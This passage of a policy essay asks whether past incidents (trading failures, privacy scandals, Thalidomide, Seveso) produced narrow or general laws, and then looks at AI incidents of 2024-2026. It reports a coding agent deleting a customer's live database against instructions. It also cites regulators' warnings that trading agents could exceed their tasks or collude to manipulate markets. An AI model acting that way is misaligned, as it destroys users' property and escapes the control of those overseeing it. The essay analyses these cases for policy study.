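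Knight had already had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate prices. It fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. The SEC wrote that Knight "reacted to the events narrowly". People who worry about lock-in expect governments to do the same after an AI incident.

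### Circuit breakers and price bands

The SEC chose its main remedy before it knew the cause of the Flash Crash. SEC and CFTC staff published preliminary findings on May 18, 2010, and final ones on September 30, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* (2010). At the time of the preliminary report, staff already expected exchanges to propose circuit breakers for individual stocks (Hamilton, 2010). The SEC approved them on June 10.

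After the crash of October 1987, exchanges adopted circuit breakers that halted the whole market after a very large fall, but the fall on May 6 was too small to trigger them. The new circuit breakers applied to individual stocks. If a stock's price moved 10 percent within five minutes, all American exchanges stopped trading it for five minutes. These rules first covered the companies in the S&P 500, and from September 2010 they also covered those in the larger Russell 1000 index and some funds.

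Under the earlier rule, the trade that moved the price still went through, which was a flaw. Its successor, "limit up-limit down", began in April 2013 and blocks such trades in advance. Computers calculate a stock's average price over the past five minutes and set a band around it, usually 5 percent either way for large companies. If a share has averaged $40, nobody can trade it below $38 or above $42. If the lowest price sellers will accept falls to $38 and those orders are still unfilled after 15 seconds, trading stops for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a share can still lose most of its value over a day, but it can't drop from $40 to a cent in an instant.

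### Controls on firms and exchanges

The Market Access Rule requires brokers to check orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC adopted it in November 2010 but had proposed it that January, so it was the kind of ready-made proposal that Kingdon's model predicts. Brokers must have controls that block orders that are clearly mistaken, duplicate earlier ones or would exceed a set share of the firm's capital. Their chief executives must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule.

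Knight broke this rule. It had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The rule had described the right safeguard more than a year before the accident, but nobody had made sure Knight's safeguard worked.

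Regulation SCI, short for "systems compliance and integrity", followed in November 2014. It requires exchanges, clearing houses and some other trading venues to test their systems, maintain backups and promptly tell the SEC about serious failures. Knight's accident was one of the reasons for the rule, but the rule doesn't cover brokers like Knight. In 2023 the SEC proposed adding the largest brokers, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

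European rules apply more directly to trading firms. Since January 2018, MiFID II, the EU's main law on financial markets, has required firms to test trading algorithms before using them and to have a "kill" function that cancels all their orders at once. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), guidance from the EU's markets regulator, describes the required limits on an order's price, value and volume, and on how often an algorithm can repeat itself. When a large order is split into smaller ones, firms should also compare the total of the smaller orders with the original, a check that Knight's old function had lost.

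The guidance came from a review that followed another flash crash, in the Nordic markets in May 2022. A Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but mistakenly created an order for $444 billion. Citigroup's systems blocked part of it, but the trader could dismiss a warning about the rest, and the bank sold $1.4 billion of shares before he cancelled the order. ESMA says firms must have "hard blocks", which traders can't override alone.

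### The rule that would have opened the code

The Flash Crash began in a market that the CFTC oversees, but the CFTC didn't propose its own main response, Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT), until November 2015. The proposal would have required trading firms, clearing firms and exchanges to have order controls, and more trading firms to register. It would also have let the CFTC inspect the source code of trading programs without a subpoena.

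Trading firms objected most strongly to the last part because they regarded their code as their most valuable secret. The CFTC narrowed the proposal in 2016 and withdrew it in June 2020. Later that year it adopted three broad principles that require exchanges to prevent disruptions, control risky orders and report serious problems, but let them largely choose the methods.

The other American rules deal mainly with orders and the systems that carry them, while Regulation AT would have given officials routine access to the programs that decided what to buy and sell. Its withdrawal is a discouraging precedent for anyone who wants regulators to inspect how AI developers train their models. The withdrawal also fits John Coffee's account of an industry regaining influence as a crisis fades, although a change of administration may explain it equally well.

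### Was speed the real problem?

All these rules treat the failures as problems of sudden price swings and faulty systems. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim argue that a deeper fault is continuous trading, in which exchanges process orders one at a time as they arrive. This makes even a tiny speed advantage extremely valuable.

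Suppose the E-Mini jumps in Chicago. A fund in New York that tracks the same index must now be worth more, but for a few thousandths of a second one firm's old offer to sell the fund is still open. That firm rushes to cancel the offer while others rush to accept it. If $N$ equally fast firms are racing, including the one that made the offer, the chance that one of the others gets there first is

$$\frac{N-1}{N},$$

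or 90 percent for ten firms. The firm that made the offer therefore often loses money on news that it saw as early as anyone. To make up for this, it charges ordinary investors a little more on each trade. Budish and colleagues found that such opportunities lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and only 7 in 2011, but the profit on each one hardly changed. Faster technology had raised the speed needed to win without reducing the prize.

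"The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race" proposes frequent batch auctions, for example ten a second. The exchange would treat all orders within the same tenth of a second as simultaneous and carry out the resulting trades at one price. A trader who was 0.1 milliseconds faster than everyone else would gain an advantage only from news in the last 0.1 milliseconds before an auction, which is 0.1 percent of the time. Otherwise traders would have to compete on price.

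The data from May 2010 support part of this argument. Kirilenko and colleagues found that in the days before the crash, high-frequency traders tended to buy just before prices rose, as the theory predicts. But even in batch auctions, the fund company's program would have sold 75,000 contracts regardless of price. Batch auctions might have reduced the rapid reselling that made the program sell faster, but they probably wouldn't have prevented the crash alone.

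No major regulator has required batch auctions, and Taiwan's stock exchange, which had long held auctions every few seconds, switched to continuous trading in March 2020. It's less clear that the first description of the problem kept regulators from adopting batch auctions. Budish and colleagues first circulated their paper proposing them in 2013, so the SEC could hardly have chosen them in 2010, the year of the crash.

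Regulators also considered other changes to how markets work. The committee that advised the SEC and CFTC made 14 recommendations, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. One was to consider making traders bear the cost of placing and cancelling huge numbers of orders. In 2016 the SEC approved IEX, an exchange that briefly delays orders to reduce the advantage of faster traders. In 2022 the SEC proposed short auctions for many orders from small investors, but it withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

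A simpler explanation is money. Exchanges sell fast connections and data feeds, and the firms that buy them have invested heavily in speed. Both would have had reason to oppose batch auctions no matter how people described the Flash Crash.

The U.S. Senate's *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (2010) records a hearing held by the Banking Committee's securities subcommittee, which was responsible for financial markets. That supports the idea that the sector influences the venue. It doesn't show that the venue blocked a law on algorithms in every sector, because there was no serious proposal for one.

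### How well the safeguards work

The case for the existing safeguards is fairly strong. The American stock market has not had another crash quite like the Flash Crash of May 2010. Regulators made market-wide circuit breakers more sensitive after that crash, and in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the breakers halted trading four times. Trading resumed the same day each time.

Price bands also work even when nobody knows the cause of a problem. They block a one-cent trade whether it comes from a careless seller, a fraudster or a bad update. This is an advantage over a rule about source code, because experts still disagree about what happened in 2010, and an AI model would be harder to interpret than the programs of that time.

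But on August 24, 2015, the price bands set off nearly 1,300 halts, mostly in exchange-traded funds. The halts made it harder for traders to judge what the funds were worth, which may have slowed the recovery. The bands also apply only to stocks and similar securities. On October 15, 2014, the yield on ten-year US government bonds plunged and rebounded within 12 minutes, for no obvious reason. Many of the same high-speed firms were active in that market, but the new safeguards didn't cover it, so even within finance, protection had stayed close to the market where the first crash happened.

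### AI trading agents in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have mostly applied existing rules to AI. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, first discussed AI agents in its annual oversight report in December 2025, according to Debevoise's *FINRA's 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Taft's *AI in the Crosshairs* quotes FINRA as saying its rules apply to generative AI "just as they apply when firms use any other technology or tool". The risks FINRA identified include "misaligned incentives" and agents exceeding their assigned task, according to the consultancy iason. FINRA suggested limiting what agents can access and tracking their actions.

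The SEC proposed a rule in 2023 on conflicts of interest in brokers' use of predictive software, including AI, but withdrew it in June 2025. Corporate Compliance Insights describes both regulators as reminding firms about current rules instead of writing new ones for AI.

ESMA takes much the same approach. It applies MiFID II and the detailed rules under it to AI, while acknowledging that neither specifically addresses it. Retraining a model can count as a material change, which requires the firm to test the algorithm again. ESMA also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large untested one. A firm that buys an algorithm remains fully responsible for following the rules. The EU's AI Act does not currently classify algorithmic trading as high-risk, so its strictest requirements for particular uses don't apply. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models still do.

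The Bank of England has been more worried. *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, said trading agents might amplify price swings if they all reacted in the same way, and might need new regulation. Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the bank is considering ways to shut agents off. This option is already familiar from MiFID II. In November, Jonathan Hall of the bank's Financial Policy Committee warned that agents could also collude (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

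Kill switches and order limits would help against an agent that behaved like Knight's faulty server. They would do less about thousands of agents that run on the same model and sell at the same moment, since each order could pass its broker's checks. Price bands would slow the fall, but the agents might keep selling once trading resumed. Collusion is even harder to catch, because none of the orders would have to be unusually large or far from the market price. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes research on how AI speculators could coordinate to manipulate investors who buy when prices rise and sell when they fall.

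Some American brokers now let customers connect AI agents from other companies to their accounts. Foster and Sherman (2026), two Democratic members of Congress, wrote to the SEC about this in June with five colleagues. They pointed out that brokers disclaim in their disclosures any responsibility for supervising the agents, and that the AI developers have operated largely outside securities regulation. They asked whether the SEC requires limits on order size, similar to the controls adopted after 2010. They also asked when a developer would have to register with the SEC and what liability it would bear. A dangerous tendency in a widely used model could affect customers of many brokers at once, and each broker would see only its own customers' orders.

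## When has one event led to a narrow law, and when to a general one?

After the car crashes and trading failures, governments wrote rules for cars and for trading, so neither case shows what it takes to get a broader law. Five older cases are more useful: American privacy law, disaster relief, drug safety, European chemical plants and genetic engineering.

Comparing laws requires a common measure of breadth, because even a law on every medicine covers only one sector. Here, a law counts as general if it also covers things that played no part in the event but could cause the same kind of harm. After a drug injures people, for example, a law on all drugs would be general, while one limited to that drug and its chemical relatives would be narrow.

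| Event | Who responded | What the new rules covered | What happened later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newspaper describes Robert Bork's video rentals, 1987 | Congress, through its judiciary committees | Video rental and sale records | Courts applied the law to streaming, but not to unrelated records |
| A stalker murders Rebecca Schaeffer, 1989 | Congress, in a crime bill | State driver records | Data brokers went on selling people's whereabouts |
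| Terrorists attack the United States, 2001 | The president and Congress | Terrorism, borders and disasters, in one department | Hurricane Katrina led to a partial repair |
| Thalidomide harms babies, made public in 1961–62 | Congress | All new drugs | Ineffective drugs left the market, and some rare diseases lost out |
| A plant near Seveso releases dioxin, 1976 | The European Community | Sites with large amounts of dangerous substances | New accidents exposed gaps, and amendments followed |
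| No disaster (biotechnology, 1986) | The White House | Each product, under an existing agency | Some products fitted no agency well |

### Video rentals and driver records

In September 1987, while the Senate was considering Robert Bork's nomination to the Supreme Court, a Washington weekly published a profile of him based on the titles of 146 films his family had rented. The list contained nothing scandalous, but senators from both parties objected strongly. A member of the House introduced a bill less than a month later, and the Video Privacy Protection Act became law in November 1988. It forbids video stores from disclosing what a customer has rented, except with written consent or in a few situations such as a court order.

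The senators knew that the problem went well beyond videos. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988), Senator Patrick Leahy warned that computer records from shops, telephones, cable television and security systems could together produce a profile of anyone. The bill that he and three colleagues introduced covered library loans as well as videos. The Congressional Record (1988) still gives its original title, which includes the words "the use of library materials or services".

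The bill lost its library half because of a dispute with the FBI, which wanted to obtain library records with a letter from its director instead of a court order. College & Research Libraries News' *Washington Hotline* reported that a House subcommittee refused on October 4, 1988, and that its chair then decided not to advance the bill. The next day the Senate committee approved a version that covered only videos.

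Congress had been protecting records one type at a time since 1970, when it passed a law on credit reports. Laws on school records, bank records, cable subscriptions and electronic messages followed, some of them prompted by a court ruling rather than a scandal. In 1977 a federal commission had recommended a broader rule, that organisations with confidential records should generally have a legal duty not to disclose them without the person's consent. But Senator Charles Grassley, one of the video bill's sponsors, saw privacy as "a specific right, one which individuals should understand", and thought legislators should define it.

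A much worse event led to the driver records law. In July 1989 an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her Los Angeles home. He had hired a private investigator, who got her address from California's motor vehicle department. California soon restricted access to such records, and Congress did the same for all states in 1994 as part of a large crime bill. By then, supporters could also cite anti-abortion activists who had used licence plates to trace people visiting clinics.

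The 1994 act limited what motor vehicle departments could disclose, but a stalker could still get an address elsewhere. In 1999 a man in New Hampshire paid an online data broker to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then killed her outside her workplace. The broker had obtained the information through a deceptive phone call. This was almost the same crime as Schaeffer's killing ten years earlier, but the act did not cover the way the killer found his victim.

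The video act has been easier to adapt because it also covers "similar audio visual materials". Courts have used those words since 2012 to apply it to streaming services, which is another case of what Streeck and Thelen call conversion. But courts could not interpret it to cover a person's medical history or location.

The United States still has no general federal privacy law. *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026* (Quinlan, 2026) describes three major attempts to pass one, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The main dispute was how far a federal law should override state laws. Lawmakers from California and other states didn't want to lose their states' protections, while Republicans at a hearing in June 2026 argued that businesses need a single national standard. Meanwhile, comprehensive state laws take effect in Oklahoma, Louisiana and Alabama in 2027, and in Vermont in 2028.

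The obstacle is mostly broad state laws rather than narrow federal ones, so this is less like lock-in than it first appears. The video act leaves the states plenty of room, since it overrides only state and local laws that require disclosures it prohibits (U.S. Congress, 1988). But each narrow law may have removed an example that might have made people angry enough to demand a general one. Senators could easily imagine a reporter reading their own rental records, and after 1988 they no longer had to worry about that. Nobody can say, though, what Congress would have done if it had left video records unprotected.

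### Disaster relief after September 11

Since 1979, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) had helped communities prepare for disasters of every kind, respond to them, rebuild, and reduce the damage from future ones. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which absorbed FEMA in 2003. The same law moved preparedness for terrorism from FEMA to the department's directorate for borders and transport. The law was very broad, but Congress based its view of the problem on one terrorist attack and applied that view to an agency that mostly dealt with floods and storms.

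Hurricane Katrina struck the Gulf Coast in August 2005 and killed more than a thousand people, and the federal response was slow and confused. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management and Homeland Security Organization* quotes a former FEMA official as saying that the country's ability to respond to natural disasters had "been weakened by diversion into terrorism". Michael Brown, who led FEMA during the hurricane, agreed, though he had an obvious interest in blaming the Department of Homeland Security. Michael Chertoff, the department's secretary, insisted that it still prepared for all hazards. He had announced a plan in July to separate preparedness from FEMA, and it took effect on October 1, a month after the storm.

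By July 2006 members of Congress had introduced 15 bills to reorganise emergency management, eight of which would have made FEMA independent again. Congress instead reformed FEMA within the Department of Homeland Security. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Emergency Management Policy Changes After Hurricane Katrina*, the 2006 law returned most preparedness work to FEMA and barred the secretary from substantially reducing its functions. The law also let FEMA's head make recommendations directly to Congress.

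Twenty years later, Congress still had not settled where FEMA belongs. A bill to take it out of the Department of Homeland Security, described in *NAMIC urges Congress to pass FEMA reform bill amid mounting disaster backlog* (Recamara, 2026), cleared a House committee in 2025. *Graves, Larsen renew push for FEMA overhaul bill* (Davidson, 2026) reported in July that the bill had not yet had a floor vote.

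Of the five cases, this is probably the best example of lock-in. A response to one event changed how the government handled very different events, and Congress found it easier to add safeguards than to reverse the original decision. But the attacks were not the only cause, since the Bush administration had begun to turn FEMA towards civil defence and counterterrorism in the spring of 2001, months earlier.

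### Why a broad arrangement can be weak

Jochim and May (2010), in *Beyond Subsystems*, call an arrangement that covers several policy fields a "boundary-spanning policy regime". May and Jochim (2012), in *Policy Regime Perspectives*, argue that the strength of such a regime depends on whether the people involved share an idea of its purpose, whether institutions direct attention to that purpose, and whether organised groups support it after the law has passed.

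They had tested homeland security on all three in a 2011 study with Joshua Sapotichne, using records of congressional hearings. They examined whether agency leaders and interest groups endorsed the idea of homeland security when they testified, which agencies took part in which debates, and whether new groups appeared after 2001. They called the regime "anemic". Officials had no common understanding of what homeland security meant, other agencies resisted the new department's attempts to take over their work, and state and local governments never became a strong constituency for it.

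Pollution control in the 1970s shows how a broad regime can work better. Congress passed several laws that reinforced one another, and the new Environmental Protection Agency got other parts of the government to pay attention to pollution. Most people could understand what pollution was, which helped. Officials have had more trouble with "critical infrastructure", another broad heading. Federal documents have defined it in different ways, and the government relies on voluntary planning with companies in 18 sectors.

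Homeland security has lasted despite its weakness. May and Jochim call this a puzzle, and suggest that contracts, grants and political advantage have kept it going. A general AI law could likewise be hard to repeal but of little use. If a legislature told the regulators of hospitals, banks and roads to cooperate on "AI safety" without settling what that meant, each would probably take the term to mean the work it was already doing.

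### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

Doctors in dozens of countries prescribed thalidomide as a sedative and for morning sickness in the late 1950s, and roughly 10,000 babies had severe deformities as a result. The drug never went on sale in the United States, because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept asking for more evidence that it was safe. But while the application to sell it was pending, the manufacturer gave more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 American doctors for what it called clinical trials. About 20,000 patients received them. At least 207 were pregnant, and 17 of those women later reported having babies with deformities.

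Senator Estes Kefauver already had a bill to increase government control over the drug industry and lower prices, but it lacked support. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* recounts that Kefauver told the press about thalidomide in July 1962 to revive the bill. Congress passed a heavily revised version that October. *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases, notes that most of the provisions on price competition had gone by then. The law still required manufacturers to prove, in properly controlled studies, that a new drug works.

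The most important part of the 1962 law required proof that a drug works. That requirement would not have kept thalidomide off the market, because it was an effective sedative. Thalidomide was unsafe, and the FDA could already refuse an unsafe drug. Some provisions did follow from the event, such as a duty to get patients' consent before testing a drug on them. But the law was broad mainly because Kefauver's bill was broad.

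The FDA's existing power had a similar origin. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved an antibacterial drug in a poisonous relative of antifreeze, and 105 people died, according to *The Role of the Food and Drug Administration in Drug Development*. A bill to reform drug law had been in Congress since 1933. The 1938 act that followed required evidence of safety for every new drug, not just those containing that solvent. When the thalidomide news broke, the country already had an agency responsible for all drugs and a law that Congress could strengthen.

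The 1962 law led the FDA to review drugs it had approved since 1938 on evidence of safety alone, and roughly 1,000 of about 3,400 products turned out not to work. But the law also made trials so expensive that companies neglected treatments for rare diseases until Congress offered them incentives in 1983. Although the law was broad, it didn't cover medical devices. The FDA got the power to approve those before sale only in 1976, after a contraceptive device called the Dalkon Shield had injured many women.

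*Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* more harshly calls the 1962 law a "knee-jerk" response that entrenched animal testing. Thalidomide does not cause birth defects in pregnant rats and mice, the most common laboratory animals, so the tests could have missed the harm that prompted the law. That is partly an argument for testing on other species, since the drug does harm unborn rabbits and monkeys. Still, Congress didn't remove the legal requirement for animal tests until 2022. A general law can also lock in a mistake, which then affects a whole industry.

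### Seveso and Europe's hazardous sites

On July 10, 1976, a reactor at a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, overheated and released a cloud containing dioxin, a highly poisonous by-product. Nobody died at the time, but nearly 200 people, most of them children, developed a severe skin disease. More than 700 people had to leave their homes, and tens of thousands of animals died or were slaughtered. The company took more than a week to confirm that the cloud contained dioxin.

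Six years later, in June 1982, the European Community adopted a directive that covered a wide range of industrial activities involving dangerous substances, far beyond dioxin or plants like this one. Companies had to identify what could go wrong and prepare for it. Where the quantities were large enough, they also had to send the authorities a safety report, and people living nearby had to be told what to do in an accident.

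The law was this broad partly because Seveso was not the only recent accident. An explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 people in 1974, and another at Beek in the Netherlands killed 14 in 1975. The plants made different products, but all kept large amounts of dangerous material near homes or workplaces. British experts had been working on general rules for such sites since Flixborough. The Community's legal powers also favoured a broad law, because they came from its common market and it could argue that different national safety rules would distort competition in any industry.

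The current version of the directive shows how a rule can attach to a danger instead of a sector. Each substance has a threshold quantity $Q$. If a site has amounts $q_1, q_2, \ldots$ of several substances with the same type of hazard, the rules apply when

$$\frac{q_1}{Q_1} + \frac{q_2}{Q_2} + \cdots \geq 1.$$

The directive's lower threshold is 10 tonnes for chlorine and 50 tonnes for ammonia. A site with 6 tonnes of chlorine and 25 tonnes of ammonia is below both, but its fractions of the two thresholds add up to 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Because the total is more than 1, the directive applies, whether the site is a water treatment works or a fertiliser factory.

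The directive still had gaps. After a fire at a chemical warehouse near Basel poisoned the Rhine in 1986, the Community strengthened the rules on storage. Explosions at a fireworks depot in Enschede in 2000 and a fertiliser plant in Toulouse in 2001 led to further amendments. The directive doesn't cover transport outside the sites. Forty-one drums of waste from the Seveso clean-up disappeared in 1982 after crossing into France and turned up the next year in a disused abattoir. The Community passed a separate law on hazardous waste shipments in 1984. But most later accidents led governments to extend the existing directive, and supporters of general AI laws hope theirs will be extended in the same way.

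### Biotechnology, divided without a disaster

The United States divided the regulation of genetic engineering among several agencies without a disaster to prompt it. By the early 1980s companies wanted to test modified organisms outdoors, and activists were suing to stop the first trial, of bacteria meant to protect crops from frost. In June 1986 the White House science office published a Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology. The office considered genetic engineering not dangerous in itself and existing laws mostly sufficient, so it left each product to the agency that already handled similar ones. The FDA took foods and drugs, the Environmental Protection Agency pesticides, and the Department of Agriculture plants that might be pests.

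The arrangement had trouble with products that crossed these boundaries. In 1998 the Environmental Protection Agency approved StarLink, a maize variety that produced its own insecticide, for animal feed but not for human food, because of concerns about allergies. Farmers and grain merchants did not keep it separate from maize meant for food, and in 2000 campaigners found StarLink in taco shells, which led to recalls of some 300 food products. The FDA regulated engineered animals under its veterinary drug rules, and took about two decades to approve a fast-growing salmon. In 2016 the Department of Agriculture concluded that a gene-edited mushroom did not fall under its rules because it contained no material from a plant pest.

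Defenders of the framework can cite scientific reviews that have found no evidence that approved engineered crops are more dangerous to eat than ordinary ones. They can also argue that a special regulator might have delayed useful products for no benefit. The White House's March 2026 position that existing bodies should regulate AI is close to the reasoning of 1986.

Officials divided the regulation of biotechnology among existing agencies because those agencies already had relevant powers and the government didn't want a new one. No first disaster determined this outcome, which is the important point for the claim about AI.

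### What separated the narrow laws from the general ones

In both cases that led to a general law, people had worked on a broad proposal before the event or soon after a similar one. Kefauver's bill was ready in 1962, and British experts had been working on the problem of hazardous sites for two years when the Seveso accident happened. But a broad plan for privacy had also existed since 1977, and the law that followed was still narrow, so preparation can't be the whole explanation.

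The breadth of an institution's authority also seems to matter. The FDA was responsible for all drugs, and the European Community could legislate for many industries at once. The United States had no such institution for privacy. Each type of record had its own committee, agency or industry, and no regulator was responsible for identifying the problems common to video rental and driver records.

People also need to see that the same harm could come from elsewhere. After Flixborough and Beek, it was hard to treat Seveso as a peculiarly Italian failure, and anyone who took medicine could imagine being a victim of an untested drug. A fault in Uber's driving software, by contrast, threatened only people on the roads. Terrorism and hurricanes call for some of the same ambulances and shelters but have entirely different causes, which may be why putting them in one department worked so badly.

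Many similar harms can reveal a shared cause better than a single dramatic one. Lupo (2023), in *Risky Artificial Intelligence*, describes how American road safety policy changed in the late 1960s, when around 50,000 people a year were dying on the roads. Until then, policy had concentrated on preventing crashes through better roads, education and traffic rules. The number of deaths made it clear that some crashes would always happen, so carmakers had to build cars that protected the people inside. Lupo also lists factors that give an incident more influence on regulation, including media coverage and how experts spread information. These factors probably explain the strength of a government's reaction better than its breadth.

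Finally, a law's breadth depends partly on what its most powerful opponents object to. The FBI objected to the library half of the video bill, which made the bill broader than the event. The drug industry fought hardest over prices, so Congress could concede on prices and still pass a law that covered every new drug.

| Case | Broad proposal | Wide authority | Shared cause easy to see | Opponents narrowed the law | Result |
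|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video records | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Narrow |
| Driver records | Yes | No | Partly | Unclear | Narrow |
| Homeland security | Yes | Yes | No | No | Broad but distorted |
| Thalidomide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | General |
| Seveso | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | General |
| Biotechnology | Weak | No | Disputed | Unclear | Divided |

### How far to trust these cases

Five cases are too few to show whether wide authority led to general laws. It was present in both general cases and absent in both narrow ones, but the general cases also involved poison and the narrow ones involved information, so either difference could have mattered. The table also covers only a few of the 16 possible combinations of the four yes-or-no conditions.

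These cases also cannot show how often anything happens, because they were chosen for their outcomes. Suppose a broad bill was ready before each of 100 accidents, and 20 of those accidents led to general laws. Of another 100 accidents with no such bill ready, only 2 did. Someone who studied only the 22 successes would find a prepared bill in 91 percent of them and might conclude that preparation nearly guarantees a general law, even though it failed to produce one 80 percent of the time.

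The video act fits worst. A broad plan was available and the sponsors described the general problem clearly, yet the law covered little more than what had happened to Bork. The lack of a privacy agency and the FBI's opposition may explain this, but such explanations are easy to find afterwards. May and Jochim mention energy policy as another field where attempts at a comprehensive approach have failed repeatedly, even after crises.

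The narrow response to the Equifax breach of 2017 is even harder to explain. Hackers stole the personal data of about 147 million Americans from the credit reporting company. Broad data security bills had been in Congress for years, and the Federal Trade Commission already had some authority over most industries. Similar breaches had made it obvious that other companies faced the same danger. But Congress responded in May 2018 by making it free to freeze a credit report, in a law that also relaxed supervision of large banks.

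## Which AI harms did governments answer first?

By December 2026, people had blamed AI for suicides, a flood of sexual images, a deadly strike on a school and a multibillion-dollar theft. The first major AI incident may already have happened, but which event it was depends on what counts as major.

Which event counts as the first major AI incident depends on how we measure harm. Elaine Herzberg's death in 2018 is an early candidate if we count deaths. If one death is too few, another candidate is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, which killed about 120 children, though AI's role in it is disputed. If we count money lost, the Flash Crash briefly wiped out a trillion dollars, but many people wouldn't call the trading programs involved AI. Public attention is harder to measure, and by that standard the first major incident could be one that hurt nobody, such as the release of ChatGPT.

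A fourth test is whether an AI system acted without instruction. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after being told to change nothing. The customer recovered the data, and few people outside the software industry noticed. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face also meets this test, on a much larger scale.

Anyone judging the lock-in claim has to choose a test before looking at what governments did, because otherwise they can always find an incident whose sector matches the new law. An incident's size alone is also a poor guide. *AI risks are here* (Bracy, 2026) reports that the privacy specialist Simon MacDougall said on a conference panel that the biggest event doesn't always drive regulation, because timing, media reaction and how shocks combine also matter.

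Governments had four quite different problems to answer before July 2026.

| Event | Main venues | Policy image | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths of young chatbot users, 2024–25 | Courts, a consumer agency, state legislatures | Child safety | California's SB 243 |
| Sexualised images made with Grok, 2025–26 | Online safety regulators, EU lawmakers | Abuse and privacy | EU ban on "nudification" |
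| Strike on a school in Minab, 2026 | The Pentagon | A wartime targeting error | No known public rule |
| Hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos, 2026 | White House and security agencies | Cybersecurity | Executive Order 14409 |

### Chatbots and children

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of intimate conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. The defendants argued that the chatbot's words were protected speech. In May 2025 a federal judge declined to accept this at an early stage of the case and let most of the claims proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided who was responsible. By then, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old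 who died in April 2025, had sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor their chatbots' effects on children. It issued the orders under its power to study industries, and they do not by themselves create any rules.

California's governor signed SB 243 the next month. The law covers companion chatbots, which are designed to meet users' social needs, and leaves out bots that only do customer service. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors that they are talking to a machine and should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue.

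This is a narrow law with a child safety image, which fits the claim, but it didn't keep a general one from passing. Two weeks earlier, the same governor had signed SB 53, which covers frontier developers. Both bills moved through the same legislature in the same year, and a politician could support both.

Harm to children may have produced a law quickly because it needs little explanation. At the panel that Bracy describes, Gill Whitehead of Oxford University said society has very low tolerance for it. Andrew Strait of the UK's AI Security Institute added that cause is hard to prove when harm happens in private conversations. SB 243 largely avoids that problem because it requires operators to have the suicide procedure even if no one can show that their chatbot harmed a particular user.

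### Sexualised images

Around New Year 2026, users of the social network X found that Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photographs and post the results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator and the European Commission opened investigations under their laws on online platforms, treating the model largely as a feature of a social network.

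The European Union also changed its AI law. In November 2025, before the scandal, the Commission had proposed the Digital Omnibus, partly to delay some of the AI Act's duties. Lawmakers added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or depict child sexual abuse. The Commission announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* that the ban took effect in December 2026. The same amendment postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI to December 2027 and August 2028.

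The Commission had proposed the delay before the scandal, so the scandal didn't cause it, even though the outcome looks like the exchange people fear, a popular narrow ban in return for weaker general rules. Opponents of these images could use the Omnibus, a bill already in progress, instead of starting a separate law, and the ban became part of the general law.

Grok's behaviour also had little to do with misalignment in the ordinary sense, because Grok did what its users asked, which its developer had failed to prevent.

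### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a Palantir system that uses AI to help find and select targets. One strike in the war hit the school in Minab. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, published by Newsweek in November, describes press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI.

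Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played.

This was the deadliest of the four events, yet it seems to have produced no public rule on AI. The venue probably explains much of that, because the Pentagon carried out the strike, holds the records and runs the investigation. By late November it had not released its findings. The public learned that children had died, but only the military could know what the software had recommended and whether anyone had checked it, so critics lacked the advantage that a focusing event usually gives them.

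The sector mattered here because it obscured the cause, and without an agreed cause governments had little to write a rule about. The lock-in claim doesn't mention this effect.

### A model that could hack

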